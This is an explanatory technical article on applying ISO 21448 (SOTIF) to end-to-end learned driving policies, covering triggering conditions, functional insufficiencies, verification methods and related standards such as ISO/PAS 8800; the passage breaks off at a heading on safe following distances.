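# Identifying triggering conditions under ISO 21448 (SOTIF) for end-to-end driving policies

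## What ISO 21448 asks for and what an end-to-end driving policy is

ISO 21448 is the international standard for harm that an automated vehicle causes even though nothing in it has broken. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the current edition, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, in June 2022. Engineers call both the standard and its subject SOTIF, after the title. The standard covers emergency systems such as automatic braking, and driving automation from Level 1, where the driver and system share control of steering and speed, to Level 5, where the system does all the driving under all conditions.

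An end-to-end driving policy is a learned model, normally a neural network, that engineers train as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned trajectory or into steering and braking commands. Driving software traditionally uses separate modules, in which one finds the objects around the car, another predicts how they will move and a third plans a path between them. SOTIF analysis normally relies on the output of the first module, because an engineer can compare it with what was on the road. An end-to-end policy may have no such output. How much of the analysis still applies depends on what the standard requires at each step and on what a given policy outputs besides a trajectory.

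### Faults and insufficiencies

The older ISO 26262 series deals with faults, such as a failed component or a coding error, that make the system depart from what its designers intended. It assumes that the intended function is itself safe.

A system that depends on sensing its surroundings can behave dangerously even when it has no fault, as ISO (2022) explains in the introduction to the SOTIF standard. The function may not perceive the environment correctly, or its algorithms may cope badly with variation in sensor input and weather. It may also make decisions that people do not expect. ISO adds that these factors are particularly relevant to machine learning, and explicitly includes the functional insufficiencies of "artificial intelligence-based algorithms" in the standard's scope.

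SOTIF is the absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards that result from functional insufficiencies in the function's specification or implementation. ISO defines a risk as unreasonable if it is unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral concepts.

The boundary between the two standards is blurry, and ISO concedes that one could read a functional insufficiency as a kind of systematic fault. The case for a separate standard is mostly practical, since the remedies differ. An engineer can fix a broken sensor by restoring it to its specification. But if a camera that meets its specification cannot make out a pedestrian against a low sun, the engineer has to change the function, add a sensor or narrow the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the function is specified to work.

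Cybersecurity attacks fall outside the standard. Reasonably foreseeable misuse falls inside it, including the driver who switches on a motorway function in a town.

### From triggering condition to harm

Clause 3 of the standard defines the steps in a causal chain. The chain begins within a scenario, a sequence of scenes over time and the actions and events that connect them.

A *triggering condition* is a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. It need not be one thing, and it need not be sudden: ISO notes that several conditions can build up gradually. (The full definition also covers conditions that leave the system unable to prevent or detect misuse, such as a driver-monitoring camera that misses an inattentive driver.)

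A *functional insufficiency* contributes to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition activates it. It can be either an *insufficiency of specification* or a *performance insufficiency*. An insufficiency of specification lies in the specification, which may be incomplete. ISO's example is an adaptive cruise control whose incomplete specification of following distance lets the car drive too close to the one in front. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability, such as a sensor's limited range.

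When an insufficiency in one element of the system is activated, it causes an *output insufficiency*, meaning that the element delivers an inadequate output, such as an object list with a pedestrian missing. That output contributes to hazardous behaviour, alone or together with inadequate outputs from other elements. For example, a camera that misses the pedestrian may do no damage if the radar detects him. ISO therefore separates single-point insufficiencies, which lead directly to hazardous behaviour, from multiple-point ones, which do so only in combination with others. When an insufficiency at the level of the whole vehicle is activated, it leads directly to hazardous behaviour, with no output insufficiency in between. This second route is important for a network that may have no separate elements.

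*Hazardous behaviour* is behaviour of the whole vehicle that is a potential source of harm. Clause 3 has no entry for the term, so its meaning comes from the surrounding entries. The developer therefore has to decide where hazardous behaviour begins, and ISO mentions physical parameters as one way to do this. A *hazard* is the potential source of harm that this behaviour creates. *Harm* follows only if the scenario also contains conditions in which the hazard can injure someone, and if nobody gains control in time.

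ISO illustrates its definition of a triggering condition with an automated emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The triggering condition is the circumstance that leads to the mistake, which could be the sign alone, the sign at a certain angle, or the sign on the outside of a bend. The performance insufficiency is in the braking system, and ISO describes it as low perception accuracy or a misclassification by the algorithm.

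In the rest of the chain, the output insufficiency is the false detection of a vehicle. The hazardous behaviour is the unwanted braking, and the hazard is a possible rear-end collision. Harm occurs if another car is following closely and its driver reacts too late.

Under ISO 21448, a condition is only a *potential triggering condition* until an engineer has shown that it can initiate the reaction. Likewise, a functional insufficiency is only potential until someone has established it. Rain, glare and worn lane markings are sensible candidates for almost any camera system, but for a particular system they remain candidates until someone has shown that they make the vehicle misbehave.

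### The four scenario areas and the main clauses

The standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developer knows of them and whether they are hazardous. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), the draft put to a vote before publication, labels the known hazardous scenarios Area 2 and the unknown hazardous ones Area 3. Area 1 holds the known scenarios that are not hazardous, and Area 4 the unknown ones that are not.

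The braking example illustrates all four areas. Signs that the test fleet has passed without incident belong to Area 1. The sign that made the car brake belongs to Area 2 once engineers have recorded and understood the event. A sign that nobody has encountered yet, perhaps one that is wet and lit from behind, may also make the car brake, and it would belong to Area 3. Area 4 contains untested signs that the system would handle well. Most of the work is moving scenarios out of Area 3 by discovering them and out of Area 2 by improving the system, until the remaining risk in both areas is acceptable.

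This work follows the order of the standard's clauses, which *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk for assisted and automated driving* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises one by one. The developer first specifies and designs the function (clause 5), then identifies the hazards its behaviour could create and sets acceptance criteria for the risk that remains (clause 6). At this stage, the developer excludes a hazardous behaviour from further analysis if each of its hazards is either generally controllable or harmless. The hazard analysis is not confined to the ODD.

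Under clause 7, the developer systematically looks for potential insufficiencies in the specification and the implementation, identifies the triggering conditions that would activate them, and feeds the results back into the hazard analysis. The developer then decides whether the function can achieve SOTIF as it is. If it can't, it is modified under clause 8 and the process starts again. The headings of clause 7 divide the search into planning algorithms, sensors and actuators, and misuse. This division follows the sense-plan-act model introduced in clause 4, which treats perceiving, deciding and moving as separate activities.

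After the developer has chosen a verification and validation strategy (clause 9), clause 10 requires them to evaluate the known scenarios that earlier steps identified as potentially hazardous. Here too the standard covers each part separately, with headings for sensing, planning and actuation before one for the integrated system.

Clause 11 concerns unknown scenarios. Nobody can list these, so the developer has to show that the residual risk from them meets the acceptance criteria, and the recommended methods include exploring real traffic and testing a fleet over a long period. An annex works through an example for emergency braking, which Betschinske and colleagues reconstruct. The false intervention should be no more likely than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. If all vehicles in a market travel M kilometres a year and have A rear-end collisions, the benchmark distance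 between collisions is

B = M / A.

The annex suggests an upper bound for M and a lower bound for A. These choices make B as long as the statistics allow, and a longer B makes the requirement stricter. The annex then treats false interventions as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant average rate. On that assumption, a system that averages one false intervention every B kilometres has a probability of e^(−τ/B) of driving τ kilometres without one. This probability falls to 5% when τ is about 3B. A fleet that drives that far without a false intervention therefore supports, at 95% confidence, the claim that the system is no worse than the benchmark.

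This works tolerably well for emergency braking. Betschinske and colleagues report that for higher levels of automation, the same derivation yields infeasibly long test distances. They examined the published methods for reducing the distance and found missing links or other substantial shortcomings in all of them.

Under clause 12, the developer reviews all of this evidence and argues for or against release. Clause 13, which was not in the standard's 2019 predecessor, requires the developer to define a process for monitoring vehicles in the field, partly to check whether the estimate of residual risk made at release was right.

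### The second edition

ISO has begun to revise the standard. DIN's *Road vehicles*, the German standards body's entry for the project, dates the start to 14 October 2025 and assigns the work to the functional safety group, ISO/TC 22/SC 32/WG 8. ISO's French-language entry, *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*, lists the project as edition 2, which will replace the 2022 text. The working draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, reached stage 20.20, the start of study, on 3 July 2026. No later stage appears to be public. A project at this stage normally still has to go through a committee draft, a draft for a wider vote and final approval, so the 2022 edition will probably remain the reference for some time.

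It is not yet clear whether the new edition will treat end-to-end systems differently. The project's scope statement repeats the 2022 text and does not mention them, but the project is at an early stage and the working group may not have revised the statement yet.

### Two meanings of "policy"

ISO 21448 and the machine-learning literature use "driving policy" to mean different things. In clause 3, ISO defines a driving policy as the "strategy and rules defining acceptable actions at the vehicle level". People can write down a policy in this sense, for example by stating how large a gap the car needs before it joins a main road. The 2021 draft devoted about ten annex pages to specifying one and covered machine learning under a separate heading.

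In machine learning, a policy is a function from observations to actions, and in a trained driving system that function is the network itself. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "learned driving policies" to mean such networks.

Using "driving policy" for both the written rules and the network can seriously harm a safety analysis, because it makes two kinds of insufficiency hard to tell apart. Suppose a car cuts in too closely. The problem is an insufficiency of specification if the written rules permitted the gap, and a performance insufficiency if the rules forbade it but the network cut in anyway. A network trained on recordings of human drivers may also have no written rules behind it.

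### Kinds of end-to-end policy

*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz et al., 2026) explains that the older modular design helps with safety because fixed interfaces let engineers assure each module independently and replace one without assuring the whole system again. The paper also notes that as prediction and planning come to depend on each other, the loop as a whole can behave badly even when every value that crosses an interface is permissible. Modular assurance therefore faced some difficulty even before end-to-end policies were introduced.

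The argument for giving up the fixed interfaces is that they can limit performance. A perception module may score well on detection while missing what the planner needs, and a planner that receives only a list of objects loses whatever else the sensor data contained. Guan and colleagues present end-to-end driving as a response to this problem. They define a system as end-to-end when its developers optimise the mapping from inputs to outputs as a learned policy, or as a differentiable system, with driving as the final objective. This definition allows internal structure, and most current systems have a good deal of it, but they differ in whether that structure includes an output that a person could check.

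A *monolithic policy* has no defined interface between perception and planning. The classic example is PilotNet, a convolutional network that learned from human demonstrations to turn camera images into steering. A current example is World4Drive, which, as Guan and colleagues describe it, plans from latent world representations and needs no perception annotation. A latent representation is the vector of internal activations through which a network passes information from input to output. World4Drive has more internal organisation than PilotNet, but it is not trained to match labelled pedestrians or lanes, so its design does not guarantee a list of them at any point in the network. An engineer can extract only the trajectory and the activations, and it would take further research to work out what the activations mean.

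A *modular end-to-end policy* keeps named sub-modules with explicit interfaces, and its developers train them jointly. UniAD is the best-known example, and Guan and colleagues treat it as a conceptual turning point for the field. Besides a trajectory, it outputs detected and tracked objects, map elements, predicted motions and an estimate of occupancy (which parts of the space around the car are filled). These outputs resemble those of a conventional perception module, but UniAD's developers optimised perception to serve planning rather than treating detection as a goal in its own right. DriveTransformer, a more recent design, uses a sparse set of queries for the different tasks.

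A *vision-language-action model* combines camera images, language and driving. Guan and colleagues describe systems that align motion with language supervision, or that reason in language to help choose an action. SimLingo, for example, plans a path and can also answer questions about the scene and comment on its own driving in text. This text is easier for a person to read than activations, but it is less clear what an engineer can learn from it about the trajectory. Guan and colleagues list grounding language in action as an open problem.

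These categories overlap in practice. A vision-language-action model that produces no list of objects is also monolithic in the sense given above, even if it describes the road in words. Developers can also train a policy to produce auxiliary outputs, such as detected objects, that the planner doesn't have to use. A SOTIF analysis therefore can't rely much on the architecture's label. The engineer needs to know which outputs exist besides the trajectory and whether the trajectory depends on them.

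### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Every end-to-end policy produces a trajectory or a command, and researchers test it in two ways. In an *open-loop test*, the policy receives recorded sensor data and proposes a trajectory, which is scored, typically by its distance from the path the human driver took. The recording continues unchanged, whatever the policy proposed. In a *closed-loop test*, the policy's actions change what it sees next, so if it drifts towards the kerb, the kerb appears closer in the next image.

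Open-loop tests are inexpensive and easy to reproduce, but they are a poor guide to safety because they don't show how errors accumulate. A policy that learns by imitation is trained mostly on situations that good drivers get into. Once it strays a little, it meets situations that were rare in its training data, where it is likely to make a larger error and stray further, until the car leaves the route or hits something. An open-loop test puts the car back on the human's path at every frame, so this process never starts. Guan and colleagues conclude that open-loop scores based on distance from the recorded path give only limited evidence of safe driving.

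There are intermediate forms. The NAVSIM benchmark uses a non-reactive simulation, in which the policy's vehicle follows its plan while other road users continue as recorded, so a car that would have braked for the policy's vehicle does not brake. The Bench2Drive benchmark uses a reactive simulator, where other traffic can respond, but the images are synthetic. Tests on real roads close the loop completely but cost much more.

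The distinction matters for triggering conditions because hazardous behaviour in ISO 21448 unfolds over time, and triggering conditions may accumulate gradually. An open-loop test can show that glare coincides with a bad plan at one instant, which is a good reason to record glare as a potential triggering condition. But to find out whether the policy would have corrected itself half a second later or steered into the next lane, the engineer needs a test in which the policy drives.

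## Which steps of the analysis depend on a perception output

Most published methods for finding triggering conditions start with the perception module, because engineers can count its errors without considering what the car did next. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) uses a four-part definition of testing: a criterion the system should meet, a metric that quantifies it, a scenario, and a reference, which is knowledge of the ideal result. In a conventional system, engineers apply all four at the interface where perception passes its object list to the planner. Even for this interface, Hoss and colleagues concluded that researchers had not sufficiently settled which criteria, scenarios and reference data to use.

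### Finding conditions from missed detections

ISO 21448 lists scenario factors that engineers might consider, but it gives no concrete method for discovering conditions that nobody has listed. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch et al., 2023) proposes one, which was developed largely at Bosch and tried on lidar.

The method begins with a Bayesian network that two lidar specialists drew from the causes they already suspected. In this type of diagram, arrows run from causes to effects, and each variable's probability depends only on its direct causes, called its "parents". The network had seven variables. Occlusion (another object hides part of the target), truncation (part of the target lies outside the field of view) and reflection directly affected missed detections. Weather affected road condition and illumination, which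 affected reflection.

The data came from a car with four roof-mounted lidars, driven mostly on European motorways, and a neural network that detected objects in the lidar data. A separate dataset recorded the objects that were really there. Adee and colleagues matched the two by position and counted every real object without a matching detection as a false negative, or miss. They then used 80% of the data to estimate the probabilities in the network by simple counting:

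θ(x|u) = M[u, x] / M[u]

Here M[u] is the number of training instances in which the parents had the values u, and M[u, x] is the number of those in which outcome x also occurred. If 200 instances had heavy occlusion, no truncation and no reflection, and the lidar missed 30 of those objects, the estimated probability of a miss under those conditions is 0.15.

The remaining 20% served as the test set. For each test instance, the method looks up the probability the network assigned to the actual outcome, then computes a p-value, the share of training instances with an outcome at least as improbable. Many instances tie, so the method uses a range of p-values. A missed car in plain view would get a very low p-value. At a significance level of 5%, about 5% of the instances in a scene should fall below the threshold by chance, so the method flags any scene in which more than 5% do. On average it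 flagged 3.68% of the test scenes, few enough for people to examine.

In the run with the most scenes flagged for missed detections, the experts examined 62 scenes. They found no new condition in 29 and attributed these to chance. The other 33 suggested candidate conditions, most often traffic density and vehicle dimensions (20 times each), but also cars loaded on a trailer. In eight cases, the problem was an error in the reference labels.

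Finally, the engineers add a candidate to the network, re-estimate the probabilities and count the flagged scenes again. If the count drops, the new network explains the data better.

| Change to the network | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density as a cause of misses | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density as a cause of occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density as a cause of reflection | +7.8% | Rejected |
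| Motorway or urban context as a cause of misses | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Vehicle activity (parked, stopped, moving) as a cause of misses | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Truncation removed as a cause of misses | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

The result for context was inconclusive because only 863 of about 200,500 data points were urban, although the paper elsewhere gives the dataset size as around 20,000 instances. The result for traffic density makes physical sense, since cars block more of each other from view in heavier traffic, but Adee and colleagues concede that a third variable could explain it.

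The study calls traffic density a triggering condition, but under ISO 21448 it is still only a potential one, because the study shows that dense traffic is associated with missed detections but not that any vehicle then did something dangerous.

The statistics don't require a perception output. An earlier paper, *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer, 2023), describes the approach as generic and applicable to the whole chain from sensing to acting. An engineer could replace "missed detection" with "braked hard without need" and run the same test on an end-to-end policy. The difficulty is collecting enough data. One lidar scene can contain dozens of labelled objects, each of which the system either detects or misses, while needless hard braking may occur once in thousands of kilometres. The earlier paper also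 estimated a miss rate for each 20-by-10-metre cell around the car and found that detection was better close to the car, but a record of braking events can't provide such a map.

### From a perception error to a dangerous car

Engineers can test whether a perception error matters by creating one deliberately and observing how the vehicle responds. In *Safety of the Intended Functionality Validation for Automated Driving Systems*, Expósito Jiménez, Macher and Watzenig (2024) start from generic insufficiencies, such as a reduced field of view, and translate each into a change to one sensor's data. For lidar, they crop the point cloud (the set of measured points) to imitate fog or snow, and add noise to imitate a dirty sensor cover.

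In their test case, with a maximum speed of 80 km/h, cropping the lidar's view to 80, 60 or 45 metres caused no hazardous behaviour. At 30 metres, the rates of hazardous behaviour and collisions were both 0.66, and at 20 metres both were 1. With injected noise, the vehicle always behaved hazardously at densities of 0.75% and above, but it collided only at the highest density, 5.97%. Counting only collisions would have missed the hazardous behaviour at the three densities in between.

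The paper also estimates risk by multiplying these rates by severity and by how often each level of visibility occurs. By this estimate, visibility of 20 metres carries more risk than 15 metres, because 15 metres is rarer. This ranking deserves some caution because the assumed frequencies fall by exactly the same factor (about 2.7) from each level to the next. That pattern looks like a mathematical assumption that real weather may not follow.

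*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) works backward from the vehicle to perception. STEAM is an error model that adds time to ISO 21448's causal chain. One missed frame may briefly delay braking, and the car can compensate by braking harder afterwards. If the detector keeps missing the same obstacle, the car eventually no longer has enough distance to stop. STEAM therefore describes hazardous errors as patterns, for example by the total time an obstacle is missing from the object list during an approach.

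MoSAFE is the accompanying method of analysis. In its worked example, a car travelling at 15 m/s approaches a stationary vehicle. If it brakes gently at 1 m/s², it stops after 15² / (2 × 1) = 112.5 metres, which leaves a gap of 5 metres. The analysts then interrupt the braking. After each interruption the car is faster or closer than it should be, and the deceleration it needs in order to preserve the gap is

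a = v² / (2(d − 5)),

where v is its speed and d the distance to the vehicle. The car can brake at no more than 8 m/s². Czarnecki and Kuwajima calculate that interruptions totalling less than 1.97 seconds cannot cause a collision, however they fall during the approach. Above 2.29 seconds a crash may injure people, and above 3.57 seconds it may reach the highest severity class. These are worst-case limits. Two interruptions of 1.9 and 2.1 seconds lead to an impact at 6 m/s in one example, and a single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment leads to the same impact.

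MoSAFE next identifies which outputs of the module before the brakes would cause such an interruption, then which outputs of the module before that one would lead to those. It repeats this step back to perception, where it derives a limit on how often the detector may miss an obstacle for that long.

The time-limit calculation uses only speed, distance and deceleration, so it applies unchanged to an end-to-end policy. Releasing the brake for two seconds is as dangerous with an end-to-end policy as with a modular system. But the backward reasoning has to stop at the policy's trajectory if there is no module upstream of it.

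### Does the analysis fail for a monolithic policy?

The argument that ISO 21448's analysis fails for a monolithic policy, with no interface between perceiving and planning, goes like this:

1. When a triggering condition activates an insufficiency in an element, the insufficiency shows itself as an output insufficiency.
2. To recognise an output insufficiency, an engineer needs a boundary at which to read the element's output and a reference value to compare it with.
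3. A monolithic policy has neither between sensor and trajectory.
4. Therefore an engineer cannot identify the functional insufficiencies of a monolithic policy, and so cannot carry out clause 7.

ISO's definitions link an insufficiency in an element to an inadequate output from that element. But they also include insufficiencies at vehicle level, which lead directly to hazardous behaviour. An engineer can identify a vehicle-level insufficiency by watching the vehicle.

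One objection to this solution comes from the standard's wording. At vehicle level, the scope mentions only insufficiencies of specification, and ISO adds in a note that developers consider performance insufficiencies for elements. A strict reader could conclude that a limit of technical capability always has to belong to an element. Another note explicitly includes performance insufficiencies at vehicle level, so the text supports either reading. The simplest answer is to treat the whole policy as one element. Czarnecki and Kuwajima read "element" as one or more hardware parts and software units, which covers a large network as well as a small one. The policy's output is the trajectory, so a bad trajectory is an output insufficiency.

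Requiring a reference value is also too strict. Even in a modular system, prediction and planning have no ground truth, as Czarnecki and Kuwajima note, because several futures are possible and several plans may be acceptable. Engineers instead judge a plan by its quality or by how far it departs from a desired policy. They don't need to know the ideal plan to see that a plan that takes the car through an occupied pedestrian crossing is inadequate.

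*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) represents safety as a quantity g, which becomes negative when the system violates a safety constraint. A simulated scenario counts as a triggering condition if g falls below zero at any time during the run. This test needs no object list, but it treats the entire scenario as the condition, even if a single reflection caused the violation.

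Premise 3 combines two different gaps. On the perception side, the reference still exists. A second set of sensors or a human labeller can establish that a pedestrian stood 40 metres ahead, but the policy has produced no detection to compare with this. On the planning side, the policy's output is available as a trajectory, but there is no single correct trajectory to compare it with. (Modular end-to-end policies close part of the first gap by producing outputs such as detected objects.)

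An engineer can still find conditions under which a monolithic policy makes the vehicle behave hazardously and estimate whether its response is acceptable, as clause 7 requires. But the engineer can't diagnose the failure, because no output shows which part of the processing went wrong.

This loss matters in practice because clause 8 asks the developer to reduce the risk, and the right remedy depends on the cause. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) analyse a hands-off driving function that switches on when it should not. They follow a cause tree, which branches from the hazard into possible causes, to a learning problem in perception. Their remedy is to use diverse sensing to make sure that the car is inside its operational design domain. For a monolithic policy, the corresponding branch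 would end at "the policy produced the wrong output", which gives the engineer little idea of what to change.

### Verification and error injection without an inner boundary

*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes test scenarios built around perception, planning and execution, much the same division as in clause 10.

Engineers can still do part of sensing verification without a perception output, such as measuring a camera's resolution or its response to glare, because these are properties of the device. But Hoss and colleagues report that the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, recommends testing perception outputs as well as trajectories, because the outputs show how far away a system detects an obstacle, whether it classifies the obstacle correctly and where it locates it. These can't be measured directly in a monolithic policy.

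The lack of a perception output affects planning verification more. Normally an engineer can give the planner a perfect object list and check whether the resulting plan is safe, which rules out perception errors as the cause of a bad plan. A monolithic policy accepts only sensor data, so the nearest equivalent is to test it on an easy scene, in clear daylight with nothing hidden. Dangerous behaviour there would be only weak evidence of a faulty decision, because the policy may still have misperceived the scene.

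Actuation verification hardly changes, because the brakes and steering still receive commands that an engineer can check. The integrated test has to make up for the verification lost elsewhere, which makes it expensive. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO 21448 suggests that for Level 3 and above, developers break down the vehicle's quantitative risk criterion into performance figures they can verify for each component, though it is vague about how. A monolithic policy is a single component, so most of the original figure remains undivided. At higher levels of automation, proving such a figure by driving leads to the infeasibly long test distances that Betschinske and colleagues described.

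An engineer can still inject errors into the sensor data of an end-to-end policy. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues cropped and corrupted the raw point cloud, and an engineer could do the same to the input of any policy that uses lidar. But the engineer can no longer remove a pedestrian from the object list for two seconds. Erasing the pedestrian from the camera images instead would test how the policy drives when no pedestrian is visible, not how it drives when it overlooks a visible one. The editing may also leave traces that affect the policy's behaviour.

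Injection at the sensor also makes it easier to confuse faults with insufficiencies. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which accompanies a toolkit for corrupting sensor data, assigns most hardware, calibration and software problems to ISO 26262, and environmental ones such as airborne particles or a contaminated radar cover to ISO 21448. But a cracked lens that lets in moisture involves both a fault and the weather, and miscalibration through ageing could fall under either standard. A fault and an environmental condition may produce images that the policy can't distinguish, so the engineer has to record which cause each injection represents.

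### Single-point and multiple-point insufficiencies

Validation becomes harder if engineers can no longer tell single-point insufficiencies, which are hazardous on their own, from multiple-point ones, which are hazardous only in combination. The text of ISO 21448 reproduced in *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025) allows developers to reduce the validation targets for multiple-point insufficiencies, subject to considerations of independence.

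Suppose a camera system and a radar system each miss one obstacle in a thousand, and the car brakes if either detects it. If the misses are independent, both systems miss only one obstacle in a million. The developer can then test each system against a target of one in a thousand, which takes far less driving than testing for one in a million. If heavy rain affects both sensors, the misses are not independent, and the developer can't claim the full reduction in driving.

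A monolithic policy may also receive both camera and radar data, but it mixes them inside one network, so it has no separate radar detection that could compensate for a missed camera detection. An engineer could blank out the camera and see whether the policy still brakes. Braking would show only that radar was sufficient in that scene with that artificial input, not that the two sensors contribute independently in traffic.

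The cautious approach is to treat every insufficiency of a monolithic policy as single-point. The distinction between single-point and multiple-point insufficiencies applies again if the car has a system outside the policy, such as a conventional emergency brake with its own radar. The developer could then argue that a dangerous trajectory causes harm only if the emergency brake also fails to respond. The developer would need evidence that the policy and the brake do not fail in the same conditions, since both may have trouble with the same unusual obstacle.

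### The road-sign case without a perception log

In ISO's road-sign example, engineers can tell that the braking system mistook the sign for a vehicle because the perception log contains a vehicle at the sign's position. Now suppose that a monolithic policy brakes at the same place. The engineers have the camera images, the planned trajectory, the brake command and millions of internal activations. At least six explanations fit this record:

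| Possible explanation | What a modular system's logs would show | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The policy treated the sign as a vehicle | A vehicle at the sign's position | More examples of signs, or another sensor |
| It recognised the sign but placed it in the car's lane | A sign at the wrong position | Better estimation of distance and road shape |
| It applied a sign meant for traffic leaving the motorway | A correct sign, followed by a lower target speed | Better association of signs with lanes |
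| It expected a nearby car to cut in | Correct objects, with a wrong prediction | Better prediction of other drivers |
| It had learned to brake at such places because human drivers did | Correct objects and predictions, with an unnecessary braking plan | Different training examples or a different training objective |
| A shadow or reflection caused the braking, and the sign was irrelevant | A false object somewhere else, or none | Investigation of the lighting conditions |

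An experiment can eliminate some of these explanations. If the engineers remove the sign from the images and the policy no longer brakes, the sign probably contributed. If they keep the sign's shape but change its symbol and the policy no longer brakes, it more likely misread the sign's meaning than mistook the sign for a vehicle. They would have to design and run a test for each pair of explanations they want to separate, whereas a perception log separates several at once.

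The choice of remedy also affects which other situations engineers should check. If the policy confuses flat reflective surfaces with vehicles, they should check lorry doors and advertising boards. If it has learned to brake where human drivers do, they should look for other places where drivers habitually slow down. Recording only that this sign triggers braking wouldn't help them find either group.

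### What is the specification of a learned policy?

Insufficiencies of specification also pose a difficulty, because it is not obvious what a learned policy's specification is. The problem is older than end-to-end driving. Hoss and colleagues report the view that developers cannot fully specify even a perception module, except by defining a training set. But such a module at least has a task that people can state, such as finding all pedestrians. For an end-to-end policy, the specification could be the training data, the loss function (which computes the number that training tries to minimize) or written requirements.

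The safety-testing company UL treats training data as part of the specification in an example from its account of the ISO standard on AI in road vehicles. A training dataset contains no examples of a certain animal, and the model later misses that animal on the road. UL regards the missing examples as an insufficiency of specification and the animal's presence as the triggering condition.

Under this reading, if a policy learns by imitating recorded drivers who often followed the car in front too closely, then following too closely becomes part of its specification. This would happen without anyone having decided whether drivers should follow that closely.

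The loss function is exactly defined, but it covers only part of what makes driving safe. A loss that measures only the distance between the policy's path and the human driver's gives the same penalty to a half-metre deviation towards a cyclist as to one towards an empty lane, so a policy can score well and still be dangerous.

Of the candidates, only written requirements express what the developer intends. ISO 21448 defines the intended functionality as the functionality specified at vehicle level, and this definition works equally well for an end-to-end policy. People can review a requirement such as "Keep a safe distance from animals on the road", even if it leaves much open.

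How engineers classify a failure depends on what they treat as the specification. Suppose a car hits a deer and the training data contained no deer. If the training data is the specification, the cause is an insufficiency of specification. If the specification is a written requirement that covers deer, the collision looks like a performance insufficiency. The engineers would collect more images of deer in either case, but in the first they should also ask what else the dataset omits, and in the second whether the policy can learn the task at all.

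A workable solution is to write requirements for the dataset and treat them as part of the specification. ISO 21448 allows this because its "specification" includes derived requirements, whatever an organisation calls them. Suppose the policy hits a deer. If the dataset requirements did not list deer, the specification was insufficient. If they did but the team failed to collect the images, the dataset did not meet its requirements, and a check should have revealed this. If the dataset contained the images, the problem may lie in the network's capability or in the loss function.

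### What ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083 add

ISO published the standard that UL describes, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard. It extends the causal chain to AI systems and contains a clause on restricting "AI output insufficiencies". It also treats dataset requirements, design, implementation and verification as separate steps, which supports the division of responsibility in the deer example.

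Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies the document to a stop sign detector. The vehicle-level safety analysis first sets an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, which engineers convert into a permissible probability of missing any one sign. They then use the camera's frame rate, the number of detections that the decision component needs and the car's braking distance to derive a requirement for the detector. It must find a stop sign on the planned path in 95% of frames within 80 metres. It must also locate signs to within 1.2 metres and have a probability above 99% of avoiding a false detection in each frame.

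At 30 frames a second, a detector that barely met the last requirement could produce a false detection about every three seconds. The design is safe only because a separate decision component can wait for several frames before it acts. For a monolithic policy, the engineer can keep the derivation's first figure, reworded as the number of times the car may fail to stop per 1,000 miles, but the per-frame figures don't apply because there is no separate detector.

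ISO/PAS 8800 does not seem to rule out such a policy. Hawkins summarises one of its requirements as a safety analysis of the AI system's outputs and, "where reasonably practicable", of its architectural elements. A developer could argue that analysing a monolithic network's internals is not reasonably practicable and examine only its trajectories. That may satisfy the wording, but the developer would still lack the diagnosis. An assessor could also fairly ask why the developer chose an architecture that made the analysis impracticable, since the developer must justify the choice of AI technology in the same phase.

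ISO/TS 5083 covers the automated vehicle as a whole. According to Simkin's (2021) description of a draft, it gives guidance on developing and validating vehicles with automated driving, mainly at Levels 3 and 4, and starts from top-level safety goals. Starting from goals suits a monolithic policy better than starting from components, because a goal such as "do not brake without cause on a motorway" applies regardless of the software's internal structure. Engineers can test the policy against that goal, but if it brakes at the road sign, they still have to work out why.

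## Defining insufficiency by the vehicle's behaviour

Engineers who can't examine what a policy perceived can still examine how the car drove. This suggests a definition: a policy is insufficient if, somewhere in its operational design domain, its trajectory departs from specified behaviour by more than a stated tolerance. In symbols, the policy π is insufficient if the ODD contains a scenario s for which

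D(τ(π, s), φ) > ε.

Here τ(π, s) is the trajectory in that scenario, φ is the specified behaviour, D measures the departure and ε is the tolerance.

The trajectory should be the one the car drives, not a single plan, because a policy normally replaces each plan several times a second.

The tolerance needs a justification. In an example about lane-keeping assistance, ISO suggests comparing the disturbance from an unwanted steering intervention with that from a gust of side wind, which drivers can normally control. A tolerance for following distance or red lights would need its own justification and unit.

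Because the definition includes the word "somewhere", one bad run is enough to prove a policy insufficient, but sufficiency can't be proved by any number of good runs. Every policy is probably insufficient somewhere in ordinary traffic, as is every human driver. The definition is still useful because ISO 21448 requires the absence of unreasonable risk and tolerates insufficiencies that rarely cause harm. After finding a departure, the engineer still has to estimate how often it will happen and how much harm it could cause.

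Most of the difficulty lies in writing φ. ISO 21448 provides a place for it in the "vehicle-level SOTIF strategy", a set of vehicle-level requirements that support design, verification and validation, but the developer has to supply the requirements.

### Safe following distances

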